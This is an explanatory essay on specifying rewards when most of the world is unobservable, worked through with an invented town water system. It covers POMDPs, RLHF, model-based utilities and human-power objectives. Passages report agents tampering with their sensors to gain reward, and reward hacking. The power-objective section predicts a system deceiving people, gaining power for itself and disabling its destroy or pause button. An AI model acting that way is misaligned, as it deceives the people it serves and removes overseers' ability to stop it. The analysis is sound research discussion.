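# Specifying a reward when most of the world cannot be observed

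## World states, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward specification is the work of turning the designer's aim into a number that a computer can calculate. This is easy for a board game, but hard when the designer cares about the condition of a whole town, or about everyone's life going well, and the system receives only a few sensor readings, test results or human ratings.

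The *world state* is everything about the world at a given moment that the designer's aim depends on, whether or not anyone observes it. The *objective*, also called the true reward, is the function of world states that the designer wants to maximise. An *observation* is the part of the world state that reaches the learning system or a human judge, possibly with noise. The *proxy reward* is the computable quantity that the designer uses to train the system in place of the objective.

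### Acting when the state is visible

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities describe how fast the room warms and cools.

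"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends more on how the designer describes the state than on the world. If a radiator stays hot for ten minutes after it switches off, the current room temperature is not enough to predict the next one, so the state must also include the radiator's heat.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take given what the system has observed; "heater on below 70°F" is one. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted:

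G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Rewards of 1, 0 and 1 with γ = 0.9 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Discounting is partly a technical convenience, since it keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. But the choice of γ is also a value judgement about how much later rewards should count. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, a reward a year away counts for about 2.6 per cent of the same reward today.

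### A town's water supply

In an invented town of 1,000 households, a learning system runs the water supply. Each day the system sets the chlorine dose and pump pressures, opens and closes valves, and can send a crew to flush a main. The objective is the share of households with safe water that day, so a day when 960 households have it scores 0.96. Chlorine and pressure sensors sit at 50 taps, each in a different household. The town can also pay for a laboratory test of a single tap, but it can't afford many such tests.

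The system cannot observe most of what matters. The other 950 taps send no readings. Even at the 50 taps with sensors, the readings do not establish that the water is safe, because water with a good chlorine level and steady pressure can still contain lead from an old service pipe. The system also cannot observe the pipes between taps, which may be cracked or hold standing water, and it cannot tell a fall in chlorine from sensor drift. It never receives the true value of the objective, such as a score of 0.96, for any day.

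The standard way to describe the first part of this difficulty is as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the state that an action leads to. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce it with a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked alike, so the robot needs some memory of what it has done and seen.

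The *belief* does that job. It is a probability distribution over world states given the observations so far, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief makes the rest of the history redundant. Their small example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third and the other three identical in appearance. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the three plain squares. It moves east twice without seeing the goal, and its belief in the last square rises from 33 per cent to 45 and then to 74. (The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which belongs with the estimation of hidden rewards.)

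Once the system has a belief, a designer can reward it with the objective's average value under that belief. If the water system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to "all safe" and 10 per cent to "a main serving 200 households is contaminated", the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this may seem strange, since the agent appears to earn reward just for believing that things are good. They defend it provided that the model of the world and of the observations behind the belief is correct. The town depends heavily on that condition, because a model that wrongly put contamination at 1 per cent would give a reward of 0.998 in the same circumstances.

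### When the reward itself does not arrive

In the textbook POMDP, the state is hidden from the agent but the reward is not. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) describe a building where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, but it receives a reward of 1 when it eats the cookie. They remark that one can always treat the reward as part of the observation. This works in their example but not for the water system, which has no reward signal to include.

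The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the opposite case, in which a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see every ball but does not know at the outset which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell by looking whether it has sorted them correctly and has to run an experiment. In the town, both problems occur together.

In such cases, the effect of missing knowledge can be measured by *regret*, which is how much lower a policy's return is than that of the best policy for someone who knew the true environment. Suppose that on Monday contamination enters a main that serves 200 households, none of which has a sensor. Someone who knew the pipes' true condition would have a crew flush the main that day. The week would then score 0.80 once and 1.00 six times, for an undiscounted return of 6.8. A policy that relies on the sensors leaves the main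 alone and collects 0.80 on each of seven days, for a return of 5.6. Its regret is 1.2, which here means 1,200 household-days of unsafe water.

One obvious proxy reward is the share of the 50 sensors that read in the normal range. This share is 1.00 every day of both weeks, so training on it cannot favour the better week. If flushing the main lowered the pressure at a few sensors for an hour, the proxy would favour the worse week. This problem is similar to reward hacking but milder. In reward hacking, a policy raises the proxy reward while the objective falls below what a known, acceptable reference policy achieves.

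Regret is a harsh measure, since even a system that made perfect use of its 50 sensors would have some. Scoring everyone on the believed share of safe households instead of the true share is a poor way to soften it. The essay on imperceptible rewards shows that expected returns stay the same, but the system is now compared with someone who knows how the world will behave and computes the reward as if they didn't.

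### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise the better of two outcomes without being able to define what makes it better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the designer therefore fits a reward to people's comparisons and then optimises it. Lambert traces the method's modern form to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared pairs of short runs from Atari games.

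To apply RLHF to a language model, developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a *reward model* to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The setting is simpler than a full MDP because a whole answer counts as one action and earns one reward, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. Lambert calls the reward model at best a proxy objective. He also describes RLHF as one part of a larger training process, which includes methods that use rewards a program can verify, as in mathematics.

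To get from choices to rewards, the designer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here G is the return, and β sets how strongly the return affects a person's choices. When β = 0, she is equally likely to pick either run, and when β is large, she almost always picks the one with the higher return. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and people whose choices follow it are called "Boltzmann-rational". Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

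The two weeks in the town have returns of 6.8 and 5.6, a difference of 1.2. If a resident knows everything that happened in both weeks, she prefers the better one with probability σ(1.2), about 77 per cent, when β = 1. The probability is 53 per cent when β = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent when β = 5.

Choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in return. A frequency of 77 per cent implies a product of 1.2, which fits a difference of 1.2 with β = 1 and equally a difference of 12 with β = 0.1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting models to individual users, fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights on the parts of the reward to sum to one. The scale mostly does not matter for choosing a policy, because multiplying every return by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It matters when the designer adds a second term to the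 reward, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, because the balance between the two terms then depends on the scale.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues: if β is known, and people see whole runs and follow the formula, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to one added constant. That is enough to determine the best policy.

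How useful this is depends on whether people's preferences follow the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the formula requires transitive preferences, a single number for each option that determines them, probabilities that depend only on differences in that number, and comparisons that are independent of one another, and that real data often violate these assumptions. The assumptions are stronger than they sound. If 77 per cent of people prefer A to B and 77 per cent prefer B to C, the formula requires that 92 per cent prefer A to C, because the two differences add to 2.4.

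A reward fitted to people's comparisons can also be wrong because the formula misrepresents what people are judging. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy trained on people's comparisons stalled at the top of the ladder. On Van Roy's account, people comparing partial runs favour the one they expect to lead to more reward later, whereas the formula counts only the reward already collected. The fitted reward therefore assigned value to the ladder itself. Van Roy and Marklund have proposed adding the estimated value of the final state to each run's score.

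Lang and colleagues accept that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but call it an optimistic assumption because they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad. This defence is fair when the aim is to prove that RLHF can fail. It does not support the result that comparisons determine the best policy, because that result depends on the assumption being true.

The resident in the example knew what had happened at all 1,000 taps, but a real judge would have to rely on the sensor logs. Lang and colleagues model such a judge as comparing the returns she expects given her belief. If the two weeks left identical logs, her expected returns are also identical, so she prefers the better week with probability σ(0), or one half, however large β is.

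### Three separate obstacles

Observing the state, specifying the reward and finding the best policy are all difficult in the town, but only the last is difficult in chess. Both players see the entire board, and Van Roy specifies the whole reward in one line: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. Yet nobody can compute perfect play from the opening position.

In the town, that search cannot be done exactly. Even if each household were simply safe or unsafe, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ world states, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and an unrestricted belief assigns a probability to each. Ahilan considers exact beliefs intractable for any problem of reasonable size. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller agree about large problems but report that in many settings an approximate belief can stay fairly close to the true one. The number of possible plans also grows very quickly.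 With just two actions and two possible observations, there are 8 conditional plans for two days, 128 for three, and more than two billion for five. Kaelbling and colleagues find that most such plans are never the best and can be discarded, which helps, but large problems remain hard. The designer therefore adapts the reward to guide a learner that has limited search and will never find the optimum.

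More computing power would not reveal lead in the water from an unmonitored tap. When part of the world's state is hidden, the designer has to determine if any observation could show whether the objective has been met, estimate what remains uncertain, and add checks where they are worthwhile. The designer also has to allow for human judges seeing only part of what happened.

The objective itself can also be wrong. Van Roy doubts that anyone can write down a suitable reward for a complex domain, where there may be infinitely many states and conveying a preference over each would take too much time and thought. The town's objective was easy to write down because its author kept it simple, but it leaves out things that matter. It adds up the share of households with safe water without discounting, so it treats one household that goes without for a year the same as 365 households that each go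 without for a day, and many residents would object to that. It also ignores whether anyone can afford the water. A designer can address these problems by writing an objective over the whole world and everyone in it, inferring people's welfare from their choices, and deciding what to measure and with what weights. Some error will remain, so the designer must also limit how far the system optimises the proxy and keep checking the proxy against the objective during use.

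## Writing an objective over the whole world and everyone in it

The town's objective is simple, but it contains several decisions. Only tap water counts, and each tap is either safe or unsafe. The individuals are households, all weighted equally, so a family of six counts as much as a man living alone. Every day also gets the same weight.

To turn "make everyone's life go well" into an objective, a designer has to decide which states of the world count, who or what is an individual, how to combine individuals' welfare, what period to cover, and which description of the world to write the objective in. In practice, the description comes first, because the other choices can refer only to things that appear in it.

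### Valuing modelled states instead of sensor readings

The easiest description to write is the list of sensor readings, which the designer knows in advance and which never changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) argues against using it, because an agent whose utility function depends only on its observations can do well by tampering with its sensors. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, as the town's objective does.) *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) had also argued that an agent built to collect reward will rearrange its environment to get that reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted.

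Hibbard's alternative has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations, choosing the program q that best explains that history, with a preference for shorter programs. It then computes utility from the hidden internal states z of that program:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all possible z

This is the objective averaged under a belief, as in a POMDP, except that the agent has to learn the model itself.

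The result is still a function of the history, but using a model helps when two histories contain the same readings and different actions. If the water system's model gives a 30 per cent chance of contamination in the main that serves 200 households without sensors, doing nothing has a modelled utility of 0.94. Sending a crew whose flushing clears nine contaminations in ten raises it to 0.994, although the sensor readings are the same.

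The drawback is that the designer must write the utility function before the model exists. This is not a problem in chess, because the designer can program the model in advance. Hibbard considers a model-based utility impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. In the physical world, which falls between these cases, the designer can supply specifications, such as a description and photographs of a person, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but says he has no general proof.

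His rule also keeps only the most probable model. Suppose there is a 60 per cent probability on a model in which every tap is safe, and 40 per cent on one in which 300 households have lead in their water. The rule gives a utility of 1.00, while averaging over both models gives 0.88. Hibbard prefers a single model because one program that includes randomness can describe an uncertain world more simply than a collection of deterministic programs can. That is a reason of convenience, and averaging seems much safer when harms are rare but serious.

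Dewey's own remedy deals with a different uncertainty, about which utility function is right. His agent holds a pool of candidates, each with a probability that depends on the history. According to the essay *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent values each possible future using the probabilities the candidates would have if that future came about. This would suit a designer who can't decide whether to prioritize the town's average household or its worst-off one. Someone still has to write down the candidates and say what would count as evidence for each.

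### Carrying the objective into a new model

A system that keeps learning may replace its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it understood them, in which case its goal would no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of states and objects in the agent's model. He rejects defining utility on sensor readings, which would avoid the crisis, because any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the designer wants in the world.

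He proposes a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find φ, he constructs a second map in the other direction. He then adjusts both maps, without using the names of the states, until each model, translated through the other, predicts the effects of actions and the sensor readings as closely as possible.

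De Blanc tests this on an agent that wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, and split the middle square of the new one almost evenly between the second and third old squares. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

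The goal in this example was easy to carry over because the agent can recognise the ends. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would give the second new square a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.503. It's hard to say whether that is right.

A more serious problem is that the map preserves the old model's omissions. Suppose the town's first model has two conditions for a street, clean (utility 1) and contaminated (utility 0), and a chemist adds a third, clean water running through lead pipes. Lead changes neither the chlorine readings nor the behaviour of the pumps, so the new condition most closely matches "clean" and gets a utility of 1. A designer who cares about lead has to correct the number by hand. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones, and offers it as a starting point.

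### Reading preferences off the physical world

Hibbard and de Blanc both rely on the designer to specify the individuals. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid this by starting from physics alone. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies preferences, summed over everyone who has them. Economists have also formalized it, but their versions start from a given list of agents with given utility functions.

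His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few values. A fixed rule updates the cells at every time step. A *history* h is the entire sequence of world states. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with the values they hold. A person would be a structure, and so would a stone, or half a person plus a stone.

To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to maximise some utility function u over histories, and asks which u best explains the choice. Bayes' theorem gives the answer for a structure that exists at time i:

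P(u | structure at i) = P(structure at i | u) × P(u) / P(structure at i)

The term P(structure at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would pick this structure. It is small when many other structures would serve u equally well. In Oesterheld's example, entropy increases almost everywhere, so we don't conclude that a thing wants more entropy just because entropy increases around it. The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with short descriptions, which penalises contrived ones such as "wants to be exactly as it is".

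The structure's welfare is the average of all utility functions under these probabilities, applied to the actual history:

U(structure at i) = Σ P(u | structure at i) · u(h), summed over all u

The objective sums this over every structure at every time step. It doesn't require a list of persons, because Oesterheld expects stones and other irrelevant structures to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision.

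A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that expectation. Suppose there are two candidate utility functions, "the taps stay safe", with a prior of 0.2, and complete indifference, with 0.8. A resident tests and boils her water. Someone who wanted safe taps would choose her structure with probability 0.06, and someone indifferent would choose it with probability 0.01. The probability that she wants safe taps is then 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.008) = 0.6. For a stone, suppose the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01. The probability that the stone wants safe taps is then 0.0002 / 0.0082, or about 0.024, so 25 stones together outweigh the resident. Since every set of cells counts as a structure, a patch of 100 cells contains about 10³⁰ structures.

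Oesterheld recognises the danger that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total. Nobody can check whether they do, because the formula is incomputable. It sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, and the prior he suggests is also incomputable. Incomputability is the main reason he calls the formalisation "not immediately applicable", even to a simulated automaton. Using it in the real world would also require knowing every particle and translating the formalisation into the actual laws of physics. The probability that a rational chooser picks a structure depends on what rational choice is, which is still debated. The infinite sum may have no finite value, although it is sometimes still possible to compare two histories term by term. And doubling someone's utility function leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles her weight in the total, a problem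 that Oesterheld explicitly sets aside.

A further objection is that there may be no utility function to find. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues this for evolved agents, whose values it says come from an immense variety of mechanisms throughout the organism rather than a separate module. Oesterheld partly agrees. He accepts that a structure has no "true intentions" behind its physics, and he averages over many candidate utility functions. But that average is itself a utility function, so his formula still gives every person a fixed ranking of whole histories. Such a ranking would not describe anyone accurately if people's values shift with their circumstances.

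### Counting what people believe

Under the 2015 formula, a resident who unknowingly drinks water with lead in it is worse off from the first glass. Hedonists would disagree, because they hold that welfare consists in how life feels to the person living it. Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018) covers one version of that view, on which happiness is believing that one's preferences are satisfied. It replaces u(h), the utility of the actual history, with E[u(h) | a], the expected utility given only the agent's physical make-up a. For example, Anna cares about the environment, and her brain carries traces of everything she has read and seen about it. If those traces suggest that the environment is in bad condition, she counts as unhappy under this formula, regardless of its actual condition.

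Oesterheld points out that the formula assumes people have drawn conclusions that they have not. Taken literally, it counts the resident as unhappy although she feels fine, because the lead in her bones is part of her physical make-up and indicates bad water. People also misjudge what they do know. A driver whose real risk of dying in a crash this year is 0.01 per cent may put it at 0.0001 per cent, and so be happier than the formula implies. The formula also does not distinguish fresh news from old, although a lottery win probably delights people more in the first week than in the tenth year.

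Using the hedonic version as a reward also brings back the problem with sensors. A convincing forged test certificate would raise the resident's hedonic welfare without making her water any cleaner. The preference version is harder to compute, but forgery doesn't improve it unless people want to be fooled.

### Rewarding what people are able to do

Heitzig and Potham give up on finding out what people want. They consider human preferences too changeable, and too hard to identify from behaviour, to build an objective on. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose to reward an AI system for people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of the objective from explicit axioms. A goal is a set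 of world states that someone might want to reach. The 2026 version builds the objective in four steps, for person h, goal g and state s:

C(g, s) = 1 if g holds in s; otherwise γₕ × the expected value of C(g, s′) in the next state s′

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over goals

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I(s)), summed over people

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η·P(sₜ)))^ρ], summed over future times t

C is roughly the probability that the person would attain the goal if she had it, discounted for delay, and it is 0 if the run ends without success. I is her individual power in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The exponent ζ rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, the value the authors favour, someone who can choose only between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total can reach each outcome with probability 0.5, so she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) =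 0 bits. P combines individual power across people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. L combines the results across times and uncertain futures, with η penalising uneven power over time and ρ penalising uncertainty.

In the 2025 version, the system receives a reward of −(Σ 2^(−ξ·I))^η at each step and maximises the expected discounted sum. With ρ = 1, the 2026 formula ranks futures in the same order, provided that individual power is the same in both. To get these forms, one must accept the axioms. One axiom is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, is an improvement. Another is that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The axioms do not settle everything, and the authors call the simple discounting in C a pragmatic choice.

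In both versions the system maximises only softly, which means it favours actions with higher scores but does not always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this because they are almost certain that the measure leaves out some aspects of power.

The 2025 paper also offers algorithms. For a small world that never returns to an earlier state, the system can calculate everything exactly by working backwards from the end. For larger worlds, it learns in two phases, first how people would behave under each possible goal, and then their capabilities and its own policy together. According to the paper, the first phase should converge, but the second may not. It also shows that the equations can have several solutions. A person who expects little from a good action takes it less often, which confirms the low expectation.

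Their one experiment placed a robot and a person in a small grid, where a locked door kept the person out of one part. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The reward can therefore produce helpful behaviour without a guess at the person's goal, but the experiment showed this only for one person in a tiny world that the robot could observe completely. The supplement gives equations for a partly hidden world but does not test them, and the 2026 paper leaves scalable estimation to later work.

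### What the power objective does to the town

Suppose a household with safe water can either spend the morning at home or go out, which is 1 bit, while a household without it has to go out and fetch some, which is 0 bits. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to one other person could make up for taking away someone's last bit. In 2026 they stated the general limit. If everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to k others can never compensate as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, cutting off one household's safe water therefore counts as an improvement if two others each go from two options to more than four. To ensure that gains to the other 999 households can never outweigh one household's loss, the designer needs 2^ξ to be at least 1,000, so ξ must be about 10. At that value, a household with 1 bit weighs 1,024 times as much in the sum as a household with 2 bits, so the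 objective depends almost entirely on the least powerful.

It also matters whether the designer combines people or time first. L combines people first and, like the town's simple sum, is the same whether one household goes without water for a year or 365 households go without for a day each, one after another. In both cases exactly one household lacks water each day, so P is the same every day, and L depends only on P. (This assumes that a household's power depends only on that day's water.) An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the reverse order, in which the designer first combines each person's power over time and then combines people. With ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, the sum that the system tries to keep low is about 33.41 million when the same household suffers all year and 33.37 million when the burden rotates, so the system prefers rotation. With ξ = 1 the two are equal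 again. Heitzig and Potham kept the order that combines people first, mainly for practical reasons. One is that it gives a reward for each moment, which reinforcement learning can use.

### Power in place of welfare

Heitzig and Potham predict several attractive behaviours from simplified examples. The system would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. It would make binding promises, so that people can plan around it, and ask for confirmation before irreversible steps. The exact predictions depend on details of the calculation. For a person who errs one time in ten, the system asks for confirmation twice in the 2025 analysis but once in the 2026 analysis, because the two differ in whether they discount the first round of questions.

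They also predict less welcome behaviour. The system might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would lead them to coordinate badly. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. In one simulation, a person has a power of 100 with the system's help and 90 without it, and there is a real chance that she would press the destroy button. The system leaves its pause button working only if it expects her to use it on fewer than about one occasion in eleven. The authors doubt that such effects are clearly undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That reply works only if the formula measures power correctly, which is in doubt when a system deceives people or resists a pause.

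Measuring power instead of welfare has a respectable basis in Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. It also means the system doesn't have to decide what is good for people. But the axioms give all goals equal weight, so being free of pain counts no more than a trivial goal such as having the kitchen tap painted blue. A person in constant pain with many options can therefore score higher than a contented person with few.

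The number of goals also depends on how finely someone lists them. If the town's designer splits "spend the morning at home" into the kitchen, the garden and the bedroom, a household with safe water rises from 1 bit to 2 even though its life hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged the problem in 2026 and suggested making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. In 2025 they had rejected a similar idea because the set of goals would behave badly when the model became more detailed. That objection still seems right, because the designer would be choosing the goals by choosing the model's level of detail.

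The approach therefore depends mostly on the world model, which has to identify the humans, estimate conditions that no sensor records, predict the effects of actions, and describe how people would behave under goals they may never have had. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which would lead the system into wishful thinking about the people it serves. They call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them, which would address the complaint about the blue tap but would require the system to infer what people want after all.

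## Testing whether any observation could reveal the reward

Every objective in the previous section depends on conditions that no sensor records. A designer can often estimate such conditions indirectly, but only if at least one observation tends to differ when they change. If none does, more data and computing power won't help, so this is worth checking before paying for either.

### Two actions and one observation

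Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a small example of a reward that no observation can reveal. A system starts in a neutral state worth 1/2 and goes left or right at every step. One direction always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. There are two hypotheses, "left is good" and "right is good", and the system receives the same observation whatever happens.

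Mistakes here are never permanent, because a correct choice at the next step leads back to the good state. In most environments of this kind a learner can try both actions and keep the better one. In this one, trying them teaches it nothing. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns an average of 1/2 per step, whether the system always goes left, alternates or tosses a coin. An agent that knows the true hypothesis earns 1 at every step after the start. The expected discounted returns are

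Uninformed: (1/2) / (1 − γ)

Informed: 1/2 + γ / (1 − γ)

The regret is the difference between the two returns, γ / (2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, the returns are 50 and 99.5, so the regret is 49.5. A longer run doesn't reduce the regret, because the system keeps losing an average of 1/2 at every step after the first.

### An average that hides the regret

Rewarding the system with the objective's average value under the system's belief does not solve this problem. In Kosoy's example, that average is 1/2 at every step whatever the system does, so the system's expected return is still 50.

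When the informed agent is scored by the same uninformed belief, it also collects only 1/2 per step. Its return falls from 99.5 to 50 and the regret from 49.5 to 0, even though the system has learned nothing and is still as likely to be in the bad state as in the good one.

Averaging is still a sound way to choose an action, given a belief. But zero regret on an averaged reward can mean either that the system behaves perfectly or that its actions don't affect its score. To tell these apart, the designer has to calculate regret with the hidden reward itself. Kosoy also objects on practical grounds that the averaged reward is a more complicated function than the original, and that a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores its special structure may need far more computation.

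### Rewards defined by observable consequences

Kosoy compares preferring the good state in this example to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affects nothing else in the world. Caring about people one will never meet is different. A donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa may never see the result, but somebody could measure it.

Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states* instead of to labels in a model. An instrumental state μ gives the probability of every observation after every possible course of action:

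μ(o | h, a) = the probability of observing o after the record h of earlier actions and observations, followed by action a

If two instrumental states give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same state. The good and bad states above both give probability 1 to the only observation, so they count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward.

An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a number to each instrumental state and satisfies two conditions. It is continuous, which here means that differences in observations sufficiently far in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on it. It is also affine:

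R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p·R(μ) + (1 − p)·R(ν)

The mixture on the left behaves like a lottery that gives μ with probability p and ν otherwise. Since no observation could distinguish the mixture from the lottery, the reward must assign them the same value.

This condition can rule out an objective even when each part of it can be tested. Suppose the town has one small water sample and can test it for lead or for bacteria, but either test uses up the sample. The objective is 1 if the water would pass both tests and 0 otherwise. In the first lottery, the water is equally likely to pass both tests or fail both. In the second, it is equally likely to pass only the lead test or only the bacteria test. Each test has a 50 per cent chance of a pass in both lotteries, so the town cannot tell them apart, although the objective averages 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The objective is therefore not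 an instrumental reward. It becomes one if the town takes a second sample of the same water, because the town can then run both tests.

Kosoy proves that instrumental rewards are exactly those that some experiment can estimate. An experiment here consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded rule r that turns the resulting record h into a number. The theorem states that for every instrumental reward with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with

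R(μ) = E[r(h)], where r lies between −2 and 2

The estimate is unbiased. A single run may give an impossible value such as −1, but the average over many runs from the same state would be correct.

The theorem concerns the state at the start of the experiment, but the experiment may ruin that state. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but opening the shutter makes the manipulators move chaotically and spoils the metal's shape. The machine must therefore leave the paperclips unseen most of the time to have any. The town faces a similar choice if it has to cut into a pipe to find out what it is made of.

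Instrumental rewards also avoid part of the problem de Blanc described, where a goal defined in an old model of the world has no meaning in a new one. Any model that predicts observations gives every instrumental reward a value, so the reward needs no translation. But the designer still has to write the reward. Kosoy suggests starting with a reward on one particular model and extending it to all instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the extension with the shortest program. How to do this well is still an open question, and Kosoy sees no reason to expect de Blanc's map between models to give an affine result.

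### What the regret bound requires

Being able to estimate a reward does not guarantee that a system will learn to act well. Kosoy proves such a guarantee for a system that sees the whole state but does not know how the world works, like the robot that can tell gold from silver but not which is heavier. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The designer supplies the reward function and, for each state, an experiment that estimates it. The expected length of these experiments never exceeds some limit t.
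- The true rules of the environment belong to a known set, and the system starts with a prior over that set.
- There are no traps, meaning mistakes whose cost keeps growing however well the system acts afterwards.

Under these assumptions there is a way of learning whose average regret per step, for γ close to 1, is at most about

C · [(τ + t) · D · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3)

Here τ is the most total reward an optimal policy can lose by starting in a bad state, D measures how varied the possible reward functions are, and C is a constant. As γ approaches 1, the bound falls to zero, but the regret per step in the left-or-right example approaches 1/2.

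The bound falls slowly, however. For rewards that the system perceives directly, Kosoy's earlier essay *dimensional regret without resets* gives a bound that depends on the square root of 1 − γ. Ignoring the logarithm, making the effective horizon 1,000 times longer divides a square-root bound by about 32 but a cube-root bound by only 10. The formula also omits a term because it vanishes faster, but Kosoy warns that this term may be large in realistic problems.

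The town does not meet these conditions. Its system cannot see the whole state, and a child who drinks lead for a year does not recover when the water improves. Kosoy leaves the case of hidden states to later work. For the town, the theory can help identify rewards the system could never learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the others.

### Outcomes after the system stops

Defining rewards by what the system could observe makes it hard to account for what happens after the system stops operating. Suppose a flood is about to destroy the town's control room. The system can divert its remaining power to the pumps, which leaves 900 households with safe water, or keep itself running for another hour, which leaves 400. If the designer represents the end of operation by a special observation that repeats forever, both endings are the same instrumental state and must have the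 same reward, so the extra 500 households make no difference to the reward once the system has stopped. Kosoy's own example is a bodyguard robot that should block a bullet even though this will destroy it.

Kosoy considers three ways around the problem. In one, the designer models the system as a "ghost" that keeps receiving observations but can no longer act. This would allow different rewards for different endings, but Kosoy thinks it is too fragile to rely on. In another, the designer accepts unobservable rewards for what happens afterwards and asks only that the system do its best given its prior. This gives no guarantee in any particular environment, and finding the best policy may take too much computation.

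Kosoy prefers to give the system an external adviser who knows which actions are dangerous. The reward after shutdown could then be anything, but the reward before shutdown would still have to be observable through a safe experiment. Kosoy expects that a regret bound can be proved for this setup but does not prove one. If the adviser's behaviour were consistent with a reward that favours shutting the system down, the system would help shut itself down.
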